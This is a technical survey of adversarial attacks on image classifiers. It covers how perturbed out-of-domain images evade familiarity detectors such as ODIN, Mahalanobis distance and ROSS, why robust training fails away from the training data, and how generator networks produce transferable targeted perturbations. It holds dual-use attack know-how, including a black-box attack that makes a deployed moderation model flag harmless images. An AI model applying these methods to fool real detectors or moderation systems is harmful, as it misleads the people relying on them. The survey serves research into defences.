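A classifier that only has labels for animals and vehicles must give a handwritten digit one of those labels, but an out-of-domain detector can reject the image instead. An attacker who starts from an out-of-domain image therefore needs a perturbation that produces both the chosen label and a high familiarity score from the detector. A perturbation that raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen label often does both, because many detectors use that confidence to measure familiarity.

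### How detectors score familiarity

Most of the detectors below are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, accepts an image if the classifier's highest probability exceeds a threshold. It relies on classifiers being less confident about unfamiliar images. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that averaged 0.62 confidence on unmodified digits averaged 0.98 on the test photographs it classified correctly.

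ODIN, a detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes this score in two ways. The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before computing the probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₁₀/T))

Sehwag and colleagues used the original setting of T = 1,000. At this temperature, all ten probabilities are close to 0.1, and the highest is approximately 0.1 × (1 + (m − z̄)/T), where m is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit. The score therefore depends on how far the largest logit is above the average, while ordinary confidence depends mainly on how far it is above the next-largest logits.

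Suppose a ten-class classifier gives image A logits of 12 and 11 for two classes and 0 for the rest, and gives image B a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the rest. Ordinary confidence is 0.73 for A and 0.94 for B. At a temperature of T = 1,000, the scores are 0.10097 for A and 0.10045 for B, so A now looks more familiar.

The second change is input preprocessing. Before scoring an image, ODIN adds a very small adversarial perturbation of its own, shifting the pixel values by 0.0014 (in these experiments) in the direction that raises the confidence. This tends to raise the confidence more for in-domain images than for out-of-domain images, which widens the gap between them.

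Other detectors work in feature space. They record the network's activations φ(x) for the training images, compute the mean μₖ of each class and estimate a covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The Mahalanobis distance from an image to class k is

Mₖ(x) = (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

and the smallest of these distances measures how unfamiliar the image is. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, moving one unit from the class mean along the first adds 1 to the distance, while moving one unit along the second adds 100. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images regardless of class.

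### Measuring a detector

A detector's miss rate is the share of out-of-domain images it accepts at a given threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of in-domain images pass. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen in-domain image as more familiar than a randomly chosen out-of-domain one.

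Suppose three in-domain images have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two out-of-domain images have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The in-domain image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. If an attacker perturbs the two out-of-domain images until they score 0.95 and 0.85, the in-domain image scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC falls to 17%.

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%. Any detector would also have an AUROC of 50% if the out-of-domain images perfectly imitated the training distribution, because nothing would distinguish the two groups. An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector tends to score the perturbed images as more familiar than real in-domain images. This is evidence that the images have moved toward an extreme of the score rather than into the training distribution.

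### Perturbed images against two detectors

Sehwag and colleagues attacked 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training dataset, they took seed images from five out-of-domain sources. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, these were MNIST, ImageNet, VOC12 (a dataset of object photographs), 10,000 photographs from the internet and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. They kept the classes of the seed images separate from those of the training data. The target was either a random class other than the current prediction or the class with the lowest probability. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the success rate for random targets rose quickly to 100% as the allowed perturbation grew, as it did with in-domain seeds.

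They then tested ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier. The calibrated classifier is not post-hoc, because its training teaches it to give every class equal probability on synthetic images near the class boundaries. Both detectors used a threshold that accepted 95% of real CIFAR-10 images. The attack minimised the classifier's cross-entropy loss for a random target class over 100 rounds of PGD. These are the miss rates:

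| Seed images | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Without perturbations, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source. Its success against perturbed noise depended on the classifier. The table shows results for a DenseNet, but with a Wide ResNet, ODIN missed nearly all the perturbed noise images.

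The 47.5% figure for the calibrated classifier is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The classifier looks much safer, since it had already missed 16.5% of unmodified ImageNet images and 11.7% of unmodified VOC12 images, but its miss rate did not approach 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace the seed with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so PGD must have failed to find perturbations that exist. They suspect that the model's gradients are uninformative.

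### Why robust training leaves other regions exposed

Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool near the images it was trained on. Sehwag and colleagues tested whether this protection extends to out-of-domain seeds. They attacked an MNIST classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier within the same L∞ budgets that the classifiers' adversarial training had used. The table shows how often the perturbed image reached a random target class:

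| Seed images | MNIST classifier, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 classifier, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain test images | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| MNIST | – | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | – |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 44.9% |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 54.9% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 46.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks that started from noise succeeded almost four times as often as attacks that started from in-domain images. The gap was far larger on MNIST, where adversarial training stopped almost all attacks from in-domain images but gave almost no protection against attacks from other images.

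The gap arises because adversarial training lowers the worst loss within a small box around each training image and does not directly constrain the classifier elsewhere. Suppose each image has one pixel value, the training images of two classes lie at 0.2 and 0.8, and the budget is 0.1. Training penalises errors between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9. A classifier that switches class at 0.5 and again at 0.95 has no errors in either range, yet a change of 0.02 can flip its label for a seed at 0.94.

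Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the boxes around all 50,000 training images together cover less than one part in 10³⁶⁸⁸ of the input space. Test images also lie outside these boxes, so the robustness must extend beyond the boxes to some degree. The table suggests that it extends best to images from the same source, less well to other photographs and hardly at all to noise.

Attacks that start from MNIST digits are an exception, since they succeeded less often against the CIFAR-10 classifier than attacks that start from in-domain images. Sehwag and colleagues speculate that the structure of MNIST images is responsible. The digits may also have started further from a decision boundary, since the classifier's confidence averaged 0.81 on unmodified digits, between 0.74 and 0.75 on the three sets of photographs, and 0.52 on noise. Many of the digits' pixels are also black, so an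 attack can only brighten them.

Success also depended on the target class. Noise seeds succeeded only 7.1% of the time when the target was the class the model considered least likely, compared with 87.9% for random targets. These rates imply an average success rate of about 98% for the other eight classes.

The guarantee from provably robust training has the same limitation. This training minimises a computed upper bound on the loss within the budget. Against an MNIST classifier trained this way, attack success rose from 0.6% with in-domain seeds to 72.1% with ImageNet seeds and 79.0% with noise. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies only around the in-domain images for which it was computed. For CIFAR-10, success rose from 15.1% to 29.1%, but that classifier was trained with a budget of 2/255 and faced attacks of 8/255. It also classified only 66.2% of clean test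 images correctly. Sehwag and colleagues also tried adding perturbed outliers to the training data, which can extend protection to some out-of-domain images.

### Near and far pairs on larger models

Large pretrained models detect unfamiliar images much better than the networks in the 2019 study, but they are not necessarily harder to attack. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Karunanayake and colleagues call an unseen class near or far depending on how close it is to a known class. Fort's near out-of-domain images came from CIFAR-10, which has similar-looking photographs of other classes, and the far images came from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

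The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score for 30 steps, without targeting any particular class. It perturbed 128 out-of-domain images and left the in-domain images unchanged. Fort also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. This detector takes the image's best match among the in-domain class names and subtracts its best match among the out-of-domain class names. These are the AUROC figures before the attack and after a perturbation of just 1/255:

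| Detector | Out-of-domain images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 (near) | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.7% | below 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | SVHN (far) | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | SVHN (far) | 97.2% | 43.2% |

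For comparison, people score about 96% on the near pair. The Mahalanobis detector did better on the far pair than on the near pair before the attack, but worse afterwards, as measured by AUROC. Images very different from the training data were therefore no harder to disguise. Fort calls this weak evidence that far pairs may be more vulnerable.

In one example, the Mahalanobis detector gave an unmodified CIFAR-10 image of an airplane a distance of about 2,800, which is typical of that dataset. The attack reduced the distance to about 600, overshooting the roughly 1,000 typical of real CIFAR-100 images. The image still visibly showed an airplane, a class that CIFAR-100 does not contain.

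These results depend heavily on image resolution. The Vision Transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 photographs before perturbing them. This gave the attack 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. In a comparison on 32 images, perturbing the small images before enlarging them lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector only to 93.1%, and that of the relative version to 90.1%. This fits the linear example, in which many small aligned changes add up. It also means that an attacker who can submit only small images would gain much less from the same perturbation budget.

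Averaging the scores of two models helped somewhat. At an input size of 224 by 224 and using the Mahalanobis distance, the individual models fell to 56.1% and 54.9% under attack, while the averaged detector fell to 68.7%, even though the attack targeted the average. With the relative distance, the averaged detector fell to 78.6%.

### Testing familiarity by blending images

If a perturbed image's resemblance to a known class is fragile, further changes to the image might expose it. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a detector called MixDiff. The detector blends the image with a second image and measures how much the classifier's uncertainty changes. It then blends the same second image with real examples of the predicted class and compares the results. In one of the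 paper's examples, CLIP mistook a train for a bus. Blending in a camel weakened the evidence for "bus" much more in the picture of the train than in a picture of an actual bus.

With one comparison image x* and one blending image a, the MixDiff score is

D(x) = h(λx + (1 − λ)a) − h(λx* + (1 − λ)a)

where h is the classifier's uncertainty and λ is the share of the original image in the blend. The full method averages over several blending images and values of λ. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so people can use it with a model they access through a remote service.

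Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff with CLIP, treating some CIFAR-10 classes as known and the others as out-of-domain. Their baseline detector used entropy, which is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when every class is equally likely. Its AUROC was 89.88% on clean images and 13.77% when the attack perturbed only the out-of-domain images. This means that if we pair a perturbed image of an unknown class with a clean image of a known class, the perturbed image looks more familiar to the detector about 86% of the time. When the attack also perturbed images of known classes to look unfamiliar, the AUROC fell to 2.68%.

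Adding MixDiff to the entropy score raised AUROC under attack from 13.77% to 31.77%, and the MixDiff score alone reached 40.28%. Blending therefore removed some of the attack's effect, but the detector still ranked most perturbed images the wrong way round. Using MixDiff alone slightly lowered AUROC on clean images, to 88.16%.

### Smoothing the score

Another approach is to score many noisy copies of each image. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe a post-hoc method called ROSS that can use almost any existing familiarity score. ROSS makes 25 copies of the image with random noise, scores each one and takes the median s. It also measures the spread σ, which is the median distance of the scores from s. The final score is

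min(c, s) + max(0, s − c) · (1 + λ/σ)

where c is a cutoff that 95% of in-domain images exceed and λ is a constant, usually 0.05. Suppose c is 0.7 and two images both have a median of 0.9. If the spread is 0.01, the final score is 1.9, but if the spread is 0.1, it is only 1.0. An image with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever its spread, so ROSS does not reward images that are consistently unfamiliar.

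Stoica and colleagues compared ROSS with ODIN and two newer detectors on CIFAR-10. One of these, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features are from a decision boundary. The other, PRO, dates from 2025 and perturbs each image to lower its familiarity score, on the theory that out-of-domain images lose more. The table gives the AUROC when an attacker perturbs out-of-domain images to look familiar, averaged over six out-of-domain datasets:

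| Detector | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| ROSS with maximum confidence | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

ROSS improves detection substantially, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 it is only slightly better than guessing. With fDBD, it missed 82% of the perturbed images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain ones. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, its best AUROC was 44.7%.

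More noise makes ROSS more robust up to a point but less accurate on clean images. With a noise standard deviation of 0.025 and a base score similar to entropy, the AUROC was 91.2% on clean images and 18.9% under the strongest attack. At 0.1, the setting used in the table, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25, they were 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector was little better than chance even on clean images.

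The improvement also suggests that many perturbed images lie in narrow regions of high scores, while real in-domain images lie in broader ones. In the linear example, random noise does not change the score on average, so it would not remove the gain from an aligned perturbation. Here, noise removes much of that gain.

### Attacks adapted to the detector

Results for detectors are hard to compare because the attacks have different aims. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) perturbed in-domain ImageNet photographs until a classifier mislabelled them, and the detector had to flag the perturbed photographs. Out-of-domain attacks test the same detectors, but they start with unfamiliar images and make them look familiar to the classifier.

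TriScore combines three signals from a trained classifier: whether the logits are unusual, how close the prediction is to changing class, and how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. It gives more weight to whichever signal is most abnormal for each image. Ten attacks made detection much harder even though they were not designed to evade TriScore. Its average AUROC was 82.7% on ordinary out-of-domain images, but between 62.1% and 72.0% against these attacks on four networks. Against the same attacks, PRO scored between 59.4% and 71.1%, maximum confidence between 58.4% and 61.4%, and ODIN between 47.8% and 63.9%.

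Gursoy and Mansard then gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore. The adapted attack tried to cause a wrong label and lower the detector's suspicion at the same time, within an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected, at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images:

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on the classifier and TriScore |
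|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

On Swin-T, the detector TriScore stopped most attacks that fooled the classifier, but it stopped almost none once the attacker took it into account. The attacker had to balance fooling the classifier against evading TriScore, and success fell to between 15% and 24% with too much weight on evasion. An attacker who starts from an out-of-domain image and faces a confidence-based detector has an easier task, because raising the target class's probability helps with both goals.

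The adapted images also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although Gursoy and Mansard had not optimised them against those detectors. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which detector a system uses.

The evidence for ROSS is less clear. The main attacks on it follow the gradient of the underlying score, such as maximum confidence, rather than the gradient of the final ROSS score. They are still much closer to adapted attacks than the ones that ignored TriScore, because raising the underlying score also tends to raise the median. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly by averaging gradients over noisy copies, but this attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about three points higher than the ordinary attack did. They report it for only one setting, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, so a better-designed attack could still lower the figures.

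### Attacks without access to the model

Nearly all these results assume white-box access, at least to the classifier. Stoica and colleagues found that black-box attacks could not reliably reduce the ROSS score within a budget of 8/255. This is more encouraging for systems that keep their weights secret, although it covers only the attacks tested.

Sehwag and colleagues had more success against a deployed content-moderation model from the company Clarifai. The model assigned each image probabilities for "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of noise, all of which the model had labelled safe. By estimating gradients from repeated queries, they moved every image into each of the four other classes, with an average confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood a platform's human moderators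 with harmless pictures that the model flags as objectionable.

They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier with printed signs and logos. They optimised the images over random changes in lighting, angle and size so that the attack would still work through a camera. The classifier assigned custom signs to the intended class 95.2% of the time, but the attack placed no limit on the perturbation within the sign's area.

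## Noise generators trained on one domain to reach a target class in another

PGD runs a new optimisation for every image. An attacker can instead train a second network, called a generator, that takes any image and outputs a perturbed version in a single pass. Training adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image, so it favours perturbations that work across many images. Those images need not come from the domain under attack, so a generator trained on paintings can then perturb photographs. The main dispute is over how much the attacker must still know about the target domain.

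### A generator trained on paintings and comics

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and then used them on ImageNet photographs. The generator G outputs an image of the same size as its input x, and clipping keeps the result within the budget, as in PGD:

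x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)))

A surrogate classifier with fixed weights then scores x′, and the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier into the generator. The training images don't need labels, because the classifier's prediction on the clean image can replace the true label.

Most of the experiments were untargeted. The generator learned to maximise a *relativistic* cross-entropy, which replaces each logit with its change from the clean image:

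−log(exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ))

Here a and a′ are the logits for the clean and perturbed images, and y is the clean image's class. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a clean image logits of 8, 2 and 0. The classifier is 99.7% confident, so the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the top logit has a magnitude of only 0.003. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the logits, which all start at zero, so its derivative has a magnitude of 0.67. In a test with paintings, switching to the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate (the share of photographs whose predicted label changed) by 7 to 9 percentage points on four victim models.

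The best results came from surrogates trained on ImageNet. With a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10/255, the generator trained on paintings had a fooling rate of 99.6% on the surrogate, 99.0% on the closely related VGG-19 and 47.9% on ResNet-152. On ResNet-152, the generator trained on ImageNet photographs had a rate of 52.6%, and the one trained on comics had a rate of 58.2%. The domain of the generator's training images therefore made little difference, but the surrogate had already learned the victim's classes from the same training data as the victim.

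A harder test reduced that advantage. The surrogate was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2017), started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, but the finished network does not predict ImageNet's classes. These are the fooling rates on ImageNet, with random noise for comparison:

| Generator's training images | VGG-19, ε = 10/255 | ResNet-50, ε = 10/255 | VGG-19, ε = 32/255 | ResNet-50, ε = 32/255 |
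|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 61.1% | 47.2% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 87.1% | 69.1% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 88.1% | 62.2% |

Some disruption carries over from X-rays to photographs, perhaps helped by ChexNet's ImageNet pretraining, but at the smaller budget the X-ray generator was only four points better than random noise on ResNet-50. At 32/255, random noise alone changes about half the labels. These attacks also only had to change the label, not reach a chosen class.

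The paper also gives a loss for targeted attacks, which adds the cross-entropy of the perturbed image for the target class to the cross-entropy of the clean image for its own class. The clean-image term depends on neither the perturbation nor any trainable weight, so as written it cannot affect what the generator learns, and training is the same as with ordinary targeted cross-entropy.

### Matching real images of the target class

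Cross-entropy trains a generator to push images across one model's class boundary, and boundaries differ between models. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, replaced the class label with real images of the target class. In their method, TTP, the generator learns to perturb images from a source distribution P so that the perturbed distribution P′ resembles the target-class distribution Q in the outputs of a pretrained network D. If D is an ImageNet classifier, those outputs are its 1,000 logits.

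In each round, the method takes N source images and N target images. It applies softmax to each output vector, so that the entries are positive and add up to 1, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P′‖Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is entry j for the perturbed image i, and qᵢⱼ is the same entry for the target image paired with it. KL divergence changes if the two sides swap places, so the loss adds both directions:

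L = KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′)

A further term, L_aug, has the same form but uses altered copies of the source images. The method randomly rotates, crops, flips or recolours each image, passes the copy through the generator, and compares the result with the target images. A pattern that works only at one position or in one colour scheme does badly on this term. Naseer and colleagues suggest that this helps transfer because an unfamiliar model may process the same features differently.

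Despite the term "distribution matching", random pairing means that minimising L and L_aug draws the perturbed images toward a central point of the target class rather than toward its full variety. Suppose D has two outputs, and that half the target images have softmax values of (0.9, 0.1) while the other half have (0.1, 0.9). If the perturbed images reproduced this split exactly, random pairing would put images with opposite values together half the time, and the average loss would be 1.76. If every perturbed image instead had the values (0.5, 0.5), which no target image has, the loss would be only 0.88.

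Neighbourhood similarity matching works against this. It compares output vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table Sˢ holds the similarity of every perturbed image to every perturbed altered copy in the batch, and Sᵗ holds the similarities among the target images. After a softmax over each row, the loss L_sim is the KL divergence between the two tables, again in both directions. If a batch has three target images with similarities of 0.5 to one another, each row of Sᵗ becomes about 0.45 for the image itself and 0.27 for each of the others. If all the perturbed images had the same output, every entry in Sˢ would be 0.33, and the loss would penalise the difference. The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim.

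In an earlier paper, *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, Wujunde (2019) matched features using synthetic images that a classifier confidently labelled "starfish" instead of real target images.

### How often the targeted perturbations transfer

For each target class, Naseer and colleagues trained one generator on 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class from the ImageNet training set. They then perturbed nearly all of the 50,000 validation photographs toward that class, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often a victim model output the target class, averaged over ten classes. GAP is a 2018 generator trained with cross-entropy, and CDA is the targeted form of the 2019 generator. The input-diversity attack is iterative optimisation that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

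| Attack | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Input-diversity attack | 3.1% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| GAP | 16.2% | 47.9% | 71.7% |
| CDA | 16.3% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 45.5% | 71.4% | 84.8% |
| TTP, trained on ImageNet | 45.8% | 68.7% | 81.6% |
| TTP, four surrogates of one family | 71.4% | 88.8% | 94.4% |

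PGD reached the target class more than 93% of the time on the surrogate model, but almost never on another model. Most of the gain came from using a generator, and matching real target images increased it further. Training on paintings worked about as well as training on photographs, and slightly better in two of the three columns of results. The generators also worked with 100 target classes instead of ten. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, 69.6% to 77.5% of images reached the target class on each of four other networks.

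Training with the altered copies raised the rate at which perturbations from ResNet-50 reached the target on VGG-16 from 63.5% to 78.8%. The gain varied widely between classes: success for "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while "grey owl" barely moved, from 56.5% to 56.7%. A separate ablation used a VGG-16 that relies less on texture because it was trained on stylised images. There, training with the loss L alone gave more than twice the transfer rate of GAP and CDA. Adding L_aug brought another large increase, and L_sim a smaller one. TTP did better after one pass through the training images than either GAP or CDA did after twenty.

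Using several surrogates helps because each learns different features of a class. For "snowmobile", Naseer and colleagues examined the unclipped outputs of two generators. The one trained with DenseNet-121 produced patterns like the vehicle's blades, and the one trained with DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. Both cues occur in real snowmobile photographs, but adding faint traces of pine trees to an image does not make it show a snowmobile.

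The method also works with a surrogate trained without class labels. When the generator was trained on features from MoCo, a network that learns from unlabelled images, its perturbations transferred better than those from GAP and CDA, which used a labelled surrogate. Training the generator still required a collection of images of the target class.

Adversarial training stops most of this transfer. Against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of just 1/255, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 reached the target class in 0.6% of cases, and those from four surrogates in 1.2%. The adversarially trained network classified 72.1% of clean test images correctly, so it should have classified the perturbed photographs as the target class about as often if they had moved into the target distribution. The low success rates suggest that most of what transfers is non-robust features that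 ordinary ImageNet models share. Doubling the attack's budget to 32/255 raised success to 16.4% with one surrogate and 34.2% with four, so a larger perturbation does add some patterns that this network also uses.

### One perturbation for every image, computed from stand-in photographs

If the training images can be paintings, their content may hardly matter. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) explain why for universal perturbations. They compared a network's 1,000 logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. With a targeted universal perturbation, the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image, so the image acted like noise.

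Unlike universal perturbations, those computed for a single image depended on that image for their effect. On their own, they produced logits that bore little relation to the logits for the image and perturbation combined. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that universal patterns contain recognisable shapes while image-specific ones look like noise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that any varied photographs would do as background. They computed universal perturbations from stand-in datasets: COCO and VOC, which contain photographs of everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm drew 32 images, added the current pattern v to all of them, and updated v to lower this loss:

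max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + v) − zₜ(x + v), −κ)

Here zₜ is the logit of the target class, and κ is a margin like the one in Carlini and Wagner's loss. The gradient passes only through zₜ. The other logits determine the stopping point, but the algorithm does not lower them, because that would add the features of unrelated classes to the pattern.

With a budget of 10/255, the resulting patterns made the networks assign many ImageNet test images to the chosen class. Averaged over eight target classes, patterns computed from VOC succeeded 74.7% of the time on VGG-16, 65.2% on ResNet-152 and 46.9% on AlexNet. Patterns from Places365 succeeded 73.4%, 62.5% and 42.6% of the time on the same networks. On GoogLeNet, the success rate was 59.9% with ImageNet training images and between 58.9% and 60.0% with the three stand-in datasets. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the background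 images have to vary as photographs do.

All these figures are for the network on which Zhang and colleagues computed the pattern. They also tested transfer among five networks with "sea lion" as the target. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar architectures, the patterns produced the target class 13.7% of the time in one direction and 44.5% in the other. Between all other pairs, success was at most 1.6%, although the patterns still changed between 35% and 60% of the labels. A universal pattern can therefore dominate one model's predictions, and even look faintly like a sea lion, without making other models predict that class.

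### The data-leakage objection

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that earlier targeted attacks were not really cross-domain. The generators were trained on paintings or other out-of-domain images, but the surrogate used to compute the loss had been trained on the dataset the attacker supposedly could not see, which they call data leakage. CDA used that dataset's labels to compute its cross-entropy, and TTP also used its images of the target class. A company that trains a model on private medical scans does not publish a second classifier trained on the same scans, so an attacker could not carry out these attacks against the company's model.

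The objection is correct about what the attacks required. For TTP, the victim and surrogate were both trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the 1,300 target images. Its results are good evidence of transfer between architectures, which most of its experiments were designed to measure, but little evidence of transfer between datasets. The same applies to the universal perturbations of Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the images but computed the patterns on models trained on ImageNet. The ChexNet experiment comes closer to a true cross-domain attack because its surrogate was trained to diagnose pneumonia rather than recognise the victim's classes, but even that surrogate started from ImageNet weights. It also had the weakest results of the experiments and no target class.

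### Aiming at a related class

An attacker whose surrogate model lacks the target class can aim at a similar class instead. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...* by optimising each image separately, without a generator.

The attacker first submits ordinary images from the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the labels it returns. If the victim labels many lizard images "snake", "lizard" can serve as a proxy for "snake". This step takes some queries, but only once. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the matches depended much more on the two datasets than on the victim's architecture. The attacker then uses the surrogate to perturb an image toward the proxy class and submits it to the victim.

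They compared two ways of computing the perturbation. One lowers the surrogate's loss for the proxy class, using momentum to smooth the updates. The other works in feature space. It trains small auxiliary classifiers to recognise the proxy class from the surrogate's activations at several layers, and then maximises the average over those layers of

p(proxy | f(x + δ)) + η · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

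where f gives the activations at a layer, p is the auxiliary classifier's probability and η is a weight. The added term rewards activations that differ from those of the clean image.

For two of the tests, they divided groups of ImageNet classes between surrogate and victim, so that the models shared neither labels nor training images. In one test the two sides had related classes, such as different kinds of dog. In a harder one, all the dogs were on the surrogate's side and all the cats and road vehicles on the victim's. For a third test, the surrogates were ImageNet models and the victims recognised the scenes in Places365. The budget was 16/255. These are some of the targeted success rates, averaged over the victims in each test:

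| Test | Victim's class | Proxy class | Attack on the output | Attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related classes | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Related classes | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Related classes | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Less related classes | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Less related classes | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
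| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Places365 | Ocean depths | Coral reef | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1% | 6.6% |

The gap between the last two columns is the clearest evidence in this line of work that class boundaries transfer badly and features transfer better. But the attacker cannot target a class that has no counterpart in the surrogate's list, and some of these pairs failed even though all of them had strong matches in the victim's outputs. Success also depended on the starting image, with 84% of monkey images classified as snakes, compared with 32% of clothing images.

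The successful cases are also hard to describe as movement toward the target distribution. The optimisation that made the victim model classify a monkey image as a snake did not involve snakes. It added features the surrogate model associates with lizards, perhaps the texture of scales, which the victim happened to associate with snakes.

The perturbations were also useful as a starting point for attacks that estimate gradients from queries. With 1,000 queries per image, attacks meant to turn images into "mustelids" (the weasel family) by way of "monkey" succeeded 81% of the time when they started from the feature attack, compared with 30% without it.

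### Using an example image as the target

Gonçalves and colleagues wanted a single generator that could target any class, including classes from datasets that neither the generator nor the surrogate had seen. Their method, Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), specifies the target with an image instead of a class label. The generator takes a source image x and a target image t, and outputs a version of x that the surrogate's intermediate layers should process much like t.

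An encoder E turns both images into grids of features, and a further module injects the target's features into the source's, position by position. A decoder then produces the perturbation. Training minimises

10 · [1 − cos(f(x′), f(t))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(t))]

where cos is cosine similarity and f gives the surrogate's activations at a middle layer. These activations keep a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so the loss is low only if the perturbed image has the target's features in the same places as the target image. The other part of the loss applies the same comparison to the generator's own encoder, which makes the generator somewhat less dependent on the surrogate. No class label appears anywhere in the formula.

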